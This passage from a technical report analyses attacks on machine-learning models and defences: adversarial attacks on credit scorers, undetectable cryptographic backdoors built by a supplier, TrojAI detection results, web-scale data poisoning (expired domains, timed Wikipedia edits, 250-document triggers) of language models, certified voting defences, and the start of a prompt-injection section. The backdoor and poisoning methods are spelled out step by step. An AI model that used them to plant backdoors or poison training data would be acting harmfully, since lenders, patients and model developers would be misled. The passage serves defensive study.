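| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

After ordinary training, the five networks were almost equally accurate, but their accuracy under attack ranged from 0% to 54%. A lender that chose among them by ordinary accuracy would have picked TabTransformer and missed STG, the only one with much resistance. Adversarial training greatly helped two networks, barely helped a third and severely harmed the other two.

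An accuracy of 0.0% is strange for a yes-or-no decision. With an 80/20 split between the classes, a network that gave every applicant the same answer would score 20% or 80%. The figures therefore probably cover only applications that the model should reject, and the TabNet that scored 0.0% probably approved all of them.

These attacks did far more damage than those of Niewzwaag and colleagues, even though they were limited by more rules. The gap has no single explanation, because the two papers differ in the fields attacked, the size of the changes and the measure of success. *TabularBench* is better evidence in one respect, because no network in the table is more accurate under attack than without it, as should be the case in a sound test.

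Simonetto and colleagues also found that tests that ignore consistency rules can make a model look more robust than it is. Such tests waste attempts on applications that contradict themselves. For networks with ordinary training, resistance to attacks that ignore the rules was unrelated to resistance to realistic attacks. An assessor should therefore ask a lender which attack its testers ran and which consistency rules they enforced.

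The benchmark covers only neural networks, and tree-based models such as XGBoost often do better on tabular data. These models have no useful gradient for PGD to follow, but they can still be vulnerable because a genetic algorithm can search for adversarial inputs using only a model's outputs.

### Lying, gaming and paying off debts

Suppose an applicant owes $5,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit, so they are using 50% of their credit. To lower the reported figure to 25%, they could lie and report a balance of $2,500, ask the card company to raise the limit to $20,000 and report that truthfully, or repay $2,500 out of their wages. The model receives 25% in every case, but only the repayment makes the applicant a better risk.

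In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) define gaming as gaining an unintended advantage through methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules. Raising the credit limit fits this definition. In their example, a school favours children from homes with many books, so parents buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

They treat the problem as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury, here the lender, publishes a classifier f, which outputs +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. The Contestant starts with true features x and may move to other features y at a cost c(x, y). The Contestant picks the y that maximises

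f(y) − c(x, y)

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a rejected Contestant changes its features only if the cost is below 2. The Jury knows this and chooses f to make as many decisions as possible that are correct for the original features x.

Suppose a lender wants to accept everyone with a score of at least 600. A loan is worth $1,000 to an applicant, and gaming the score costs $20 a point. Applicants who start between 550 and 600 will then pay to reach 600. If the lender moves the cut-off to just under 650, only people who started at 600 or more can reach it for less than the loan is worth. The lender gets the decisions it wanted, but good applicants who started between 600 and the new cut-off now have to spend up to $1,000 on gaming, and those who can't or won't lose the loan.

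Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a nearly optimal classifier when costs, like these, depend only on how good the starting point and the destination are. With arbitrary costs, even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding one that no small adjustment would improve is also intractable under a standard assumption. Both are worst-case results, and a lender can still shift a cut-off.

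A bigger limitation for credit is that everyone in the game is judged by their original features, so the applicant who repaid $2,500 counts the same as the one who raised the limit. A lender that followed the game literally would make it harder to qualify by paying off debts, even though it should encourage repayment.

A lender can catch a lie by checking payslips and bureau records, but checking does not help against the raised limit, because everything in that application is true. The lender would do better to choose fields that are harder to game, such as the balance in dollars instead of as a percentage of the limit. Many lenders keep their scoring rules secret instead. Hardt and colleagues object that the rules may leak, that outsiders can often work them out from decisions, and that the law sometimes requires transparency.

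### A backdoor locked with a signature

A lender that buys its model also risks a backdoor planted by the supplier. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company called Snoogle to train a loan classifier. The model is accurate when the bank tests it on applications that Snoogle has never seen. But Snoogle has built in a backdoor and secretly sells a "profile-cleaning" service, which tells customers how to change a few digits of their application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it.

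The backdoor relies on digital signatures like those that could protect medical scans, with a secret key for signing and a public key for checking. It works like this:

1. Snoogle trains an honest model and adds a component that checks signatures using the public key.
2. The component splits each application into its main content and some spare digits, and tests whether the spare digits are a valid signature of the content.
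3. In ordinary applications they aren't, so the honest model decides.
4. For a paying customer, Snoogle signs the content with its secret key and tells the customer which digits to enter. The check succeeds and the component changes the decision to approval.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test that only submits applications and looks at the decisions can distinguish this model from the honest one. The proof assumes, as most cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Even examples of successful applications don't help, because each signature is valid only for its own content.

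Testing fails because there are too many patterns of spare digits to try. If only one in 2^128 is valid, a tester trying a trillion patterns a second would need about 10^19 years to get through them all. The bank can't count on retraining to remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any neural network so that it gives the same answers but further training by gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

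However, a signature in the widely used Ed25519 scheme is 512 bits long, and the last two digits of a dollar amount hold fewer than seven bits. Snoogle would need 78 such fields to hide one signature, but the Lending Club data has only 28 fields of any kind. A shorter secret code of 20 bits would fit into four amounts, but about one application in a million would then trigger the backdoor by accident, so a bank could find it by running several million tests. The attack better suits models that process photographs, long documents or years of transactions, which have more room for a signature. A bank can also make the attack harder by rounding amounts and standardising addresses before they reach the model.

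### When the bank can read the weights

An expert who examined the model's code might well notice a component that checks signatures, but couldn't produce an application that triggers it. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide this component, but for a much narrower class of models, they prove that a supplier can hide a backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data.

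Their main example is a network with a single hidden layer that computes

h(x) = sign( sum over i of w_i · cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i)) )

The training program draws the vectors g_i at random and learns only the weights w_i. A dishonest supplier follows this program exactly but uses rigged random numbers. It chooses a secret vector k and draws each g_i so that g_i · k is close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 1.5. Adding k to an application then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign and so flips the decision.

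Without k, nobody can efficiently tell these vectors from ordinary random ones, if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe. Newer encryption standards rely on similar problems being hard. The paper also gives a backdoor of this kind for networks with one layer of ReLUs.

This result has two practical weaknesses. The same vector k works for every application, so a bank that obtained one altered application and its original could find k by subtracting one from the other. Developers also normally train all the layers of a network, which might destroy the pattern in the random vectors. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor can survive this training.

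The result also limits mathematical proofs of robustness like those for the aircraft networks. Suppose a verifier could efficiently prove that honestly trained networks of this type have no adversarial examples. It would fail on the backdoored networks, where nearly every input has an adversarial example, so it could be used to distinguish the two kinds of network. If the lattice problems are hard, no efficient method can do that, so no such verifier exists for these networks.

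The bank could supply the random numbers itself and require proof that the supplier used them. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computing than the training alone. The proof also helps only if the bank already knows which training program it wants, and a bank that hires a supplier for the supplier's expertise usually doesn't.

A supplier that provides only training data has far less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model solely through the labels of its training examples, as many backdoors planted through training text do. The model has to learn the trigger from those examples, so a defender with full access to the model and the same number of labelled examples can rerun the same training and learn the trigger too. However, someone has to find those examples first, and a bank that doesn't suspect a backdoor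 won't have any.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a buyer might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. The method needs only the model's outputs. The paper compares this to people washing their hands without knowing whether there are germs on them.

Suppose the correct score is a linear function f with no constant term, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. To score a suspicious application x without submitting it to the model, the bank picks r at random, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second score from the first. Both inputs are random, so they are very unlikely to trigger the backdoor. The bank repeats this with many values of r and combines the results in a way that a few wrong ones can't distort. The full method chooses inputs that each look like a typical application.

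Randomised smoothing is not a reliable defence against a supplier's backdoor. It uses only the model's outputs on noisy copies of x, and a supplier can make the model wrong throughout the neighbourhood of x without noticeably lowering its overall accuracy.

The guarantee holds if the true relationship between applications and repayment is close to a linear or polynomial function, or to certain simple yes-or-no rules such as shallow decision trees. But when the relationship is that simple, a bank may not need the supplier's complicated model. On the Lending Club data, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.904 and the transformer 0.905. A logistic regression has only one weight per field, so a supplier couldn't hide a signature check in it. For this task, the cheapest protection against a dishonest supplier may be to train a simple model in-house.

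### What TrojAI found

The US government has tested how well experts can find more ordinary backdoors. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, started its TrojAI programme in 2020. Teams received collections of models, some clean and some with backdoors, and built software to tell them apart. NIST and other testers then ran the software on models that the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results.

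Two approaches to detecting backdoors worked best. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, is fast but becomes less effective as models get larger. Trigger inversion searches for a pattern that reliably forces a model to give a particular output. It takes much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful approach.

The best trigger-inversion software had an AUC of 0.91 on the first image classifiers in 2020, 0.96 on object detectors in 2022, and 1.00 on language models in April 2024. But in February 2024, the AUC was only 0.71 on models that detect malicious network traffic. The test rounds did not include credit scoring.

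The perfect result for language models came from tests on backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. Testers also tried the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied widely, and in the worst case a detector did little better than guessing. A dishonest supplier could choose such a backdoor deliberately, because people would still pay for a trick that gets a loan approved half the time. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, detectors performed much better on weak backdoors, with a median loss in AUC below 0.05.

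All of this is consistent with the theory. Trigger inversion searches for one small pattern that works on many inputs, but a signature backdoor has no such pattern, because every application needs its own signature. The rigged cosine network does have one, the vector k, but finding it requires solving the lattice problem. Reese and colleagues list cryptographically secure backdoors among the threats that still need work.

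False alarms are a more common problem. Clean models often contain shortcuts learned from the data that behave like backdoors, which the programme calls natural trojans. Detectors were also sensitive to details such as the learning rate used in training. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, and one supplied model in a hundred has a backdoor. Of 1,000 models, it would flag 9 of the 10 with backdoors and 99 of the 990 clean ones. A bank could not break a contract because of an alarm alone, but it could use one as a reason to look more closely.

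Removing backdoors is also an unsolved problem. On classifiers of street signs, one method reduced the triggers' success rate to 7% while keeping about 96% of ordinary accuracy. Its designers trained it on 288 networks and knew which half had backdoors. A bank that buys a single model has no such collection. Reese and colleagues also warn that defenders can't be sure a repaired model is free of backdoors.

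### What bank supervisors ask for

On 17 April 2026, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7, the guidance that had shaped how banks validate models since 2011. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also withdrew the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

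According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance should matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers AI models other than generative and agentic ones, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, so it applies to conventional credit-scoring models. A lender that uses a language model to read applicants' documents would need other guidance for that part of its system.

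A summary of the FDIC's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists effective independent challenge, oversight of outside suppliers and documentation throughout a model's life. Attack tests would fit naturally under independent challenge, in which people who did not build a model question it critically. The summary overstates the force of these practices by calling them requirements. The FDIC said in its release, quoted in Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026), that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism".

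The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets binding rules for how banks and other financial firms use outside technology services. A bank remains responsible for what it outsources, and its contracts for critical or important functions must include rights of access, inspection and audit. Institutions selected by supervisors must also undergo threat-led penetration tests, normally at least every three years, in which experts imitate real attackers on live systems. A scoring service that a supplier runs for a bank fits these rules well, but a model file that the supplier delivers once and no longer maintains fits less obviously, because DORA covers services provided on an ongoing basis.

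A contractual right to audit the finished model would not help a bank find the backdoor in the rigged cosine network, because no efficient audit would detect it. The bank could protect itself better with a contract that gave it the training data, the code and control over the random numbers, so that it could repeat the training itself.

A lender could also run a simple model of its own beside the supplier's and send an application to a person when the two results differ widely. This would expose a backdoor that turns a clear refusal into an approval, much as comparison with the GPS route exposed wrong turns in the simulated cars. A backdoor might still get borderline applications approved, because even two models without backdoors often give different results for those.

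## Poisoned training data and medical language models

A supplier that trains a model can plant a backdoor in it directly, but an outsider can also change a model by getting material into its training data. Developers of large language models collect text from millions of websites, and nobody reads most of it before training. An attacker can publish false or doctored material without having access to a developer's computers or knowing which developers will collect it.

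### Forms of poisoning

Suppose several clinics contribute labelled chest X-rays to train a model that detects pneumonia. A dishonest employee could swap labels at random. This indiscriminate poisoning makes the model worse for every patient, so the developer will probably notice it when measuring accuracy. In targeted poisoning, the employee might change labels from pneumonia to healthy only for patients over 90. The model would then miss pneumonia in that group, but its overall accuracy would hardly change.

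A doctor who rechecked the labels would catch both attacks, but not clean-label poisoning, which *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) defines as requiring the label of each poisoned example to look correct to a human inspector. An attacker could slightly change the pixels in X-rays of healthy people so that the network computes almost the same internal features for them as for an X-ray of one particular patient with pneumonia. The network learns to label those features "healthy" and may then misdiagnose that patient from an unaltered X-ray.

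An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding a trigger, such as a small mark, to some pneumonia images and labeling them healthy. The model then learns to treat the mark as a sign of health.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word of a text. The text has no separate labels to check, so a false sentence is itself a wrong training example. *Layer of Truth* (2025) studies "poisoning by repetition", in which a developer updates a model on newly collected text that keeps repeating a false claim. This kind of poisoning needs no trigger, and the false statements don't have to outnumber the true ones. After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on a smaller set of example answers, which an attacker can also poison.

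### How attackers reach public web data

Most researchers who studied poisoning assumed that the attacker could already edit the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two cheap ways for an attacker to get that access.

One poisoning attack exploits the way researchers share large image collections. Because of storage costs, copyright and privacy, the maintainer publishes a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. Some of the domain names expire, and anyone who buys one can put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned pictures.

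The buyer of a domain can't change the captions, but can choose image addresses whose captions already contain a useful word. To test this, the researchers replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. In 60% of cases, the model gave a chosen picture the wrong label that the researchers intended.

To check whether anyone still downloaded these collections, they also bought six expired domains from each of ten collections, served no pictures, and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They found no signs that anybody had already done this. The one suspicious domain in the collection they could check most thoroughly belonged to a speculator showing advertisements.

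The second method targets Wikipedia, which many developers use for training. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but developers download periodic copies of the encyclopedia instead of the live pages. The copying program goes through the articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can usually predict to within about half an hour when it will reach a given article. If the attacker makes a false edit shortly before the article is copied, the edit stays in the copy even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live page.

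Carlini and colleagues estimated, without making any edits themselves, that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles in this way. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%. They don't expect anyone to reach these shares, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive accounts. However, an attacker interested in a few drug articles would not need to poison that many.

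### What content hashes can and cannot do

The researchers recommended that maintainers publish a hash of every picture, and six of the collections now do. They also added an option to the most popular download program that discards any picture that doesn't match its hash. This stops the expired-domain attack completely, but it also discards a lot of good data, because website owners often resize or recompress pictures for innocent reasons. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those were unchanged, so a strict check would discard more than 60% of the pictures still available.

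A perceptual hash tolerates small changes to an image, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes the check, much as they can use projected gradient descent (PGD) to craft an image that misleads a classifier.

Carlini and colleagues proposed copying Wikipedia's articles in random order, or holding each copy for a day and applying corrections before release. Editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would leave a fifth as much vandalism in the copy.

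Like a valid signature on a medical scan, a matching hash doesn't show that the content was true in the first place.

### False medical articles

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested data poisoning on The Pile, a widely used collection of training text including medical papers and ordinary web pages. According to TechSpot, they chose 20 topics each in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They used GPT-3.5, a commercial language model, to write articles that looked like medical research but gave dangerous advice.

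The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* reports an output of 50,000 articles per field, or 5,000 per topic. This implies that the team attacked ten topics in each field and kept the other ten for comparison. The 50,000 articles cost less than $100.

The team then trained six small language models, each with 1.3 billion parameters (weights), on poisoned text and a seventh on unpoisoned text. Each model's training data contained 31.4 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For each field, false articles replaced 0.5% of the tokens in one model's training data and 1% in another's.

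These models continue a text instead of answering questions, so the team gave each one the name of a medical topic followed by a word such as "treatment" or "risks" and let it write a passage. They judged by hand whether each of hundreds of passages from poisoned and unpoisoned models could harm a patient. The poisoned models produced more harmful passages on the attacked topics and, TechSpot reports, on other medical subjects.

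To find the smallest share of poisoned training data that would have an effect, Alber and colleagues tested lower shares, this time using false claims about vaccines. The lowest share with a significant effect was 0.001%, in a model with 4 billion parameters. According to their account, quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, this took 2,000 articles (one million of 100 billion tokens), which cost $5 to generate and increased harmful content by 4.8%.

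The 4.8% increase at the 0.001% share is probably in percentage points. TechSpot reports that a little over 7% of answers were wrong at this share, and a relative increase of 4.8% would be far too small to detect in a few hundred passages. Carew, who summarised the study for physicians, gives a p-value of 0.038, which means that if the poison had no effect, chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about 4% of the time. The 0.001% result is therefore the least certain in the study, although most accounts lead with it. The evidence at 0.5% and 1% doesn't depend on it.

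The researchers poisoned only models they had trained themselves. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the study's senior researcher works, wrongly implies that they also poisoned GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. They only estimated that a similar attack on LLaMA 2 would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100.

### Why the medical benchmarks missed it

The poisoned models did about as well as the unpoisoned one on all five medical benchmarks, which developers routinely use to evaluate medical language models. All five consist of questions, many from medical exams, with a fixed set of answers. The tester counts the listed answer that the model gives the highest probability as its choice. The model never writes advice, so the benchmarks can't measure whether its advice is dangerous.

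These exams also cover the whole of medicine. If 1% of the questions concerned vaccines, a model that got all of them wrong would lose at most one percentage point, which a developer could easily mistake for ordinary variation. The models' small size may also have hidden some damage, because they probably guess at many exam questions and poisoning can't remove knowledge they don't have.

Larger models can also pass these benchmarks after being poisoned. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, GPT-4o fine-tuned on poisoned medical examples scored close to clean versions on three of them.

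Alber and colleagues also tried to repair their poisoned models. They instructed one to follow the best medical evidence and gave it relevant abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical papers. They fine-tuned another on 16,407 medical questions with answers. None of these attempts significantly reduced harmful output. However, they had not trained the models to follow instructions, so the instruction was unlikely to help. Also, poisoning 0.001% of the training data had raised harmful output by only about five points, and a small test could easily miss an improvement of that size.

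### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

The team had more success with a filter that checks what a model writes. It compares the text with a knowledge graph, which is a database of medical concepts and the relations between them. The one they used held 21,706 concepts and 416,302 relations. The filter has three main steps:

1. GPT-4 breaks a passage into simple statements with two concepts and a relation, such as "aspirin – may treat – hemorrhagic stroke".
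2. A smaller model finds the closest matching concepts and relation in the graph, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma".
3. If the graph doesn't contain the matched statement, the filter treats it as false. For a negative statement, such as "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke", it reverses the verdict.

The filter caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. These figures look good because so much of the test set was harmful. The supplement also gives an accuracy of 78.1%. Together, the three figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the filter flagged about 56% of the harmless ones.

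In ordinary use, most of the filter's warnings would be false alarms. Suppose 70 of every 1,000 answers are harmful, as in the model with the least poison. At the same error rates, the filter would catch 64 of them but also flag about 525 of the 930 harmless answers. A doctor who saw a warning on more than half of all answers would soon stop reading the warnings.

The false alarms occur because the third step counts any statement missing from the graph as false, even if it is true. A hospital could reduce them by using a more complete graph or by applying the filter only to a narrow subject such as drug interactions. A major advantage for buyers is that the filter works on any model's output without access to the training data. NYU Langone describes it as easy to run on consumer hardware, but the tested version sent each passage to GPT-4, so a hospital would need its own model for the first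 step to keep patients' data in-house.

### 250 documents

A fixed share of the training data, such as 0.001%, amounts to more text as the dataset grows. Many researchers therefore expected larger models, which train on more data, to be harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

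The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on up to 260 billion tokens. Each model's training text contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. If the attack worked, the model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

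The researchers measured perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. They counted the attack as a success if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size tested and raised perplexity by more than 200.

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Poisoned share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
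| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 250 | 0.00016% |

An attacker needed about 250 documents to poison the largest model, the same as for the smallest. If the attack had required a fixed share of the training data, the largest model would have taken about 5,400. One person can publish 250 pages in an afternoon. As developers collect more text, an attacker has more places to publish but still needs about the same number of documents.

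Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned text to learn the behaviour. In their tests, the amount of clean text in between made little difference.

It is not known whether this also applies to false medical claims. The trigger phrase didn't occur in ordinary text, so nothing in the clean data contradicted what the model learned about it. A false claim about vaccines is contradicted by accurate text about them, and a larger dataset contains more of that text. The estimate of 40,000 articles for LLaMA 2 assumes that the share of poisoned text in the data matters, and 250 documents might be far too few to change what a large model writes about vaccines in general. An attack meant to produce false advice only after a certain phrase would be closer to what Souly and colleagues tested.

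Gibberish is also a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, which the researchers chose because they could measure it during pretraining. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive later safety training, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In a separate test with a backdoor that switched the model's language to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

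The fine-tuning tests come closer to a real attack. The researchers poisoned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, so that it refused harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Fine-tuning data often come from contractors or a company's own staff, so an attacker at this stage would probably be an insider.

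In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) conclude from 41 earlier studies that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a medical AI system, regardless of the size of its dataset. They also point out that radiology technicians and records staff add data as part of their jobs. The point about access is sound, but the numbers are weaker because the best evidence for a fixed count comes from language models, and the paper's examples of attacks on hospitals are hypothetical. Its estimate that a hospital would often need six to 12 months to notice an attack is also hypothetical.

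### When clean data strengthen the poison

Adding clean data can make an attack work better. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the lists, and it never answered in German.

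Next they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when an ordinary question mentioned Michael, and never when one didn't. When they fixed the total at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 59% with 30% of the lists poisoned and disappeared when all of them were poisoned.

The explanation that Clarke and colleagues propose is a simple regression. Let a be the part of the German behaviour that the model attributes to the task of continuing number lists, and b the part that it attributes to the name Michael. In every poisoned example the task and the name occur together, so those examples require only that

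a + b = 1

Training then tends to put most of the weight on a, so an ordinary question from Michael that doesn't involve number lists gets an English answer. The clean lists involve the same task without the name or the German instruction, so they require a = 0. That leaves b = 1, and the name alone now triggers German.

The number lists work only if the model that writes them and the model that learns from them start from the same weights. But Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern without a second model. They trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled images of other digits. The classifier then misread 9.8% of those other digits as 7 when they had a patch. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without patches to the training data, the share rose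 to 60.5%.

The effect was smaller for harmful behaviour. One model learned from examples of cheating on tasks, each with an instruction allowing it. Under that instruction, its rate of harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions rose from 6.7% to 15.7% when clean examples made up 80% of the data.

An auditor who trains a test model on only a suspicious dataset could find nothing wrong, even though the same data would create a backdoor when mixed with the customer's other training data. The auditor has to train the test model on the full mixture or test the finished model.

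### Provenance records and filtering

A provenance record lists where each item of training data came from, when the developer collected it and who has changed it since. It lets a developer leave out sources that anyone can write to. Alber and colleagues sorted the parts of The Pile this way, classing PubMed, court opinions and patents as stable, and web crawls, video subtitles and public code as vulnerable. PubMed supplied most of the medical material, but web crawls supplied a significant part.

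"Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks" classes Wikipedia as a stable source because volunteers moderate it, but acknowledges that a well-timed edit could get through. TechSpot adds that even PubMed contains treatments that doctors have since abandoned. Developers can use provenance to see who reviewed a text, but a reviewed text can still be wrong. Provenance helps most after an attack, when developers need to find everything from the same source and retrain the model without it.

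Filters try to judge documents by their text. A program could easily spot Souly and colleagues' documents, since several hundred random tokens don't look like any human language. False medical articles are harder to detect because they read like research. Clarke and colleagues' number lists contained nothing a reader could object to. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed more generally that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

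Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a captioned picture only if it appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the filter would also remove most rare material, which may be the only material available on an uncommon disease.

### Certified voting

One defence gives a mathematical guarantee without anyone having to recognise the poison. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data among many models and let them vote:

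1. Compute a hash of each training example and use it to assign the example to one of, say, 1,000 groups.
2. Train one model on each group, using a procedure that always produces the same model from the same data.
3. Run all 1,000 models on the input and return the label with the most votes.

An attacker who adds one example changes one group, and so at most one model. Suppose 620 models vote "pneumonia" and 380 vote "healthy", a lead of 240 votes. Each poisoned example can at worst move one vote from "pneumonia" to "healthy", which cuts the lead by two. The vote is still 501 to 499 after 119 poisoned examples, but one more makes it a tie. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) describes the usual rule for ties, which picks whichever label comes first in a fixed order. The guarantee therefore covers 120 added examples if "pneumonia" comes before "healthy" in that order, and 119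 if it comes after.

It covers only half as many edits to existing examples, because an edit can change an example's hash and move it to another group, which can change two models.

The guarantee holds no matter which examples the attacker chooses. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that it also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data. A trigger that would is an adversarial example, and an attacker who has one doesn't need to poison the training data.

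Accuracy limits how many models a developer can split the training data among. On handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee that adding more than 500 training images would not change the predicted labels of at least half of the test images, but on CIFAR-10 photographs they could guarantee this for only nine added images. Photographs are harder to classify, and each model has few to learn from. If a developer split 50,000 training photographs among 1,000 models, each would get 50.

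*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example in several models, in a pattern that limits how many votes one poisoned example can affect. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* argues that, if its conjecture is right, both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee.

Splitting the training data among many models and having them vote on each answer is impractical for large language models. Dividing 260 billion tokens among 1,000 models leaves 260 million for each. Souly and colleagues used about 20 tokens per parameter, and at that ratio 260 million tokens are enough for a model with 13 million parameters, a thousandth of the size of their largest. Training 1,000 full-sized models instead would take 1,000 times the data and computation, and every answer would require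 running all of them. Models that write free text also rarely produce identical answers, so it isn't obvious how to count their votes.

Even then, 1,000 models would have to vote at least 751 to 249 to guarantee that 250 poisoned documents had not changed the result, however ties are broken. Voting suits small models with a few possible outputs. For example, a lender could divide the 396,030 loans in the study by Niewzwaag and colleagues into 1,000 groups of about 396 and train a logistic regression on each within minutes.

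### What a buyer can verify

Developers of commercial language models rarely disclose their training data, so a hospital that buys a closed model can't search that data for the source of a problem. Outsiders can do this when the data is open. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025), for example, examines public pretraining collections to see how their contents affect what models say about unsupported medical claims.

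A hospital could ask for a contract that requires the supplier to keep provenance records and a hash of every training document. If someone later discovers a set of poisoned articles, an independent auditor could compute their hashes and check whether they were in the training data, without seeing the rest. This works only for exact copies. The hospital could also ask how the supplier deals with data poisoning, which the FDA's draft guidance lists among the threats to medical devices.

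*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that benchmark scores can't serve as a primary safety signal. It recommends testing models with deliberate misinformation and checking their answers against medical knowledge bases.

The hospital can have clinicians read answers on the subjects it will use the model for. If they read 300 answers to typical questions and find none harmful, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such answers are harmful. A test of this size would have been enough to reject the least poisoned model, which gave harmful answers about 7% of the time. The hospital can decide whether to buy the model without knowing whether the harmful answers come from an attack, ordinary mistakes on the web or the model's own errors. It can't tell these causes apart because, unlike Alber and colleagues, it has no unpoisoned model for comparison.

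Such tests can't rule out a backdoor, so the hospital also has to limit the damage one could do, for instance by requiring a doctor to approve any prescription the model suggests.

An organization that fine-tunes a supplier's model on its own records has much more control over those records than over the supplier's training data. It can log who contributed each record, keep hashes and restrict who may make changes. It should repeat the clinicians' test after fine-tuning, even if the supplier's model and the records each passed separately, because clean data can activate poison that was previously harmless.

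## Hidden instructions to language-model assistants

Prompt injection attacks a trained language model through the text it reads, unlike poisoned training data, which changes a model before anyone uses it. The attack is most dangerous for assistants, which are language models connected to a user's mail, files or software tools.

### Commands and data in one prompt

When an assistant summarises an email, its software combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the email into a single prompt. Developers usually mark where the email starts and ends, but the model processes these markers as tokens, like the rest of the prompt. The markers make the model less likely to follow instructions in the email, but they can't guarantee that it won't.

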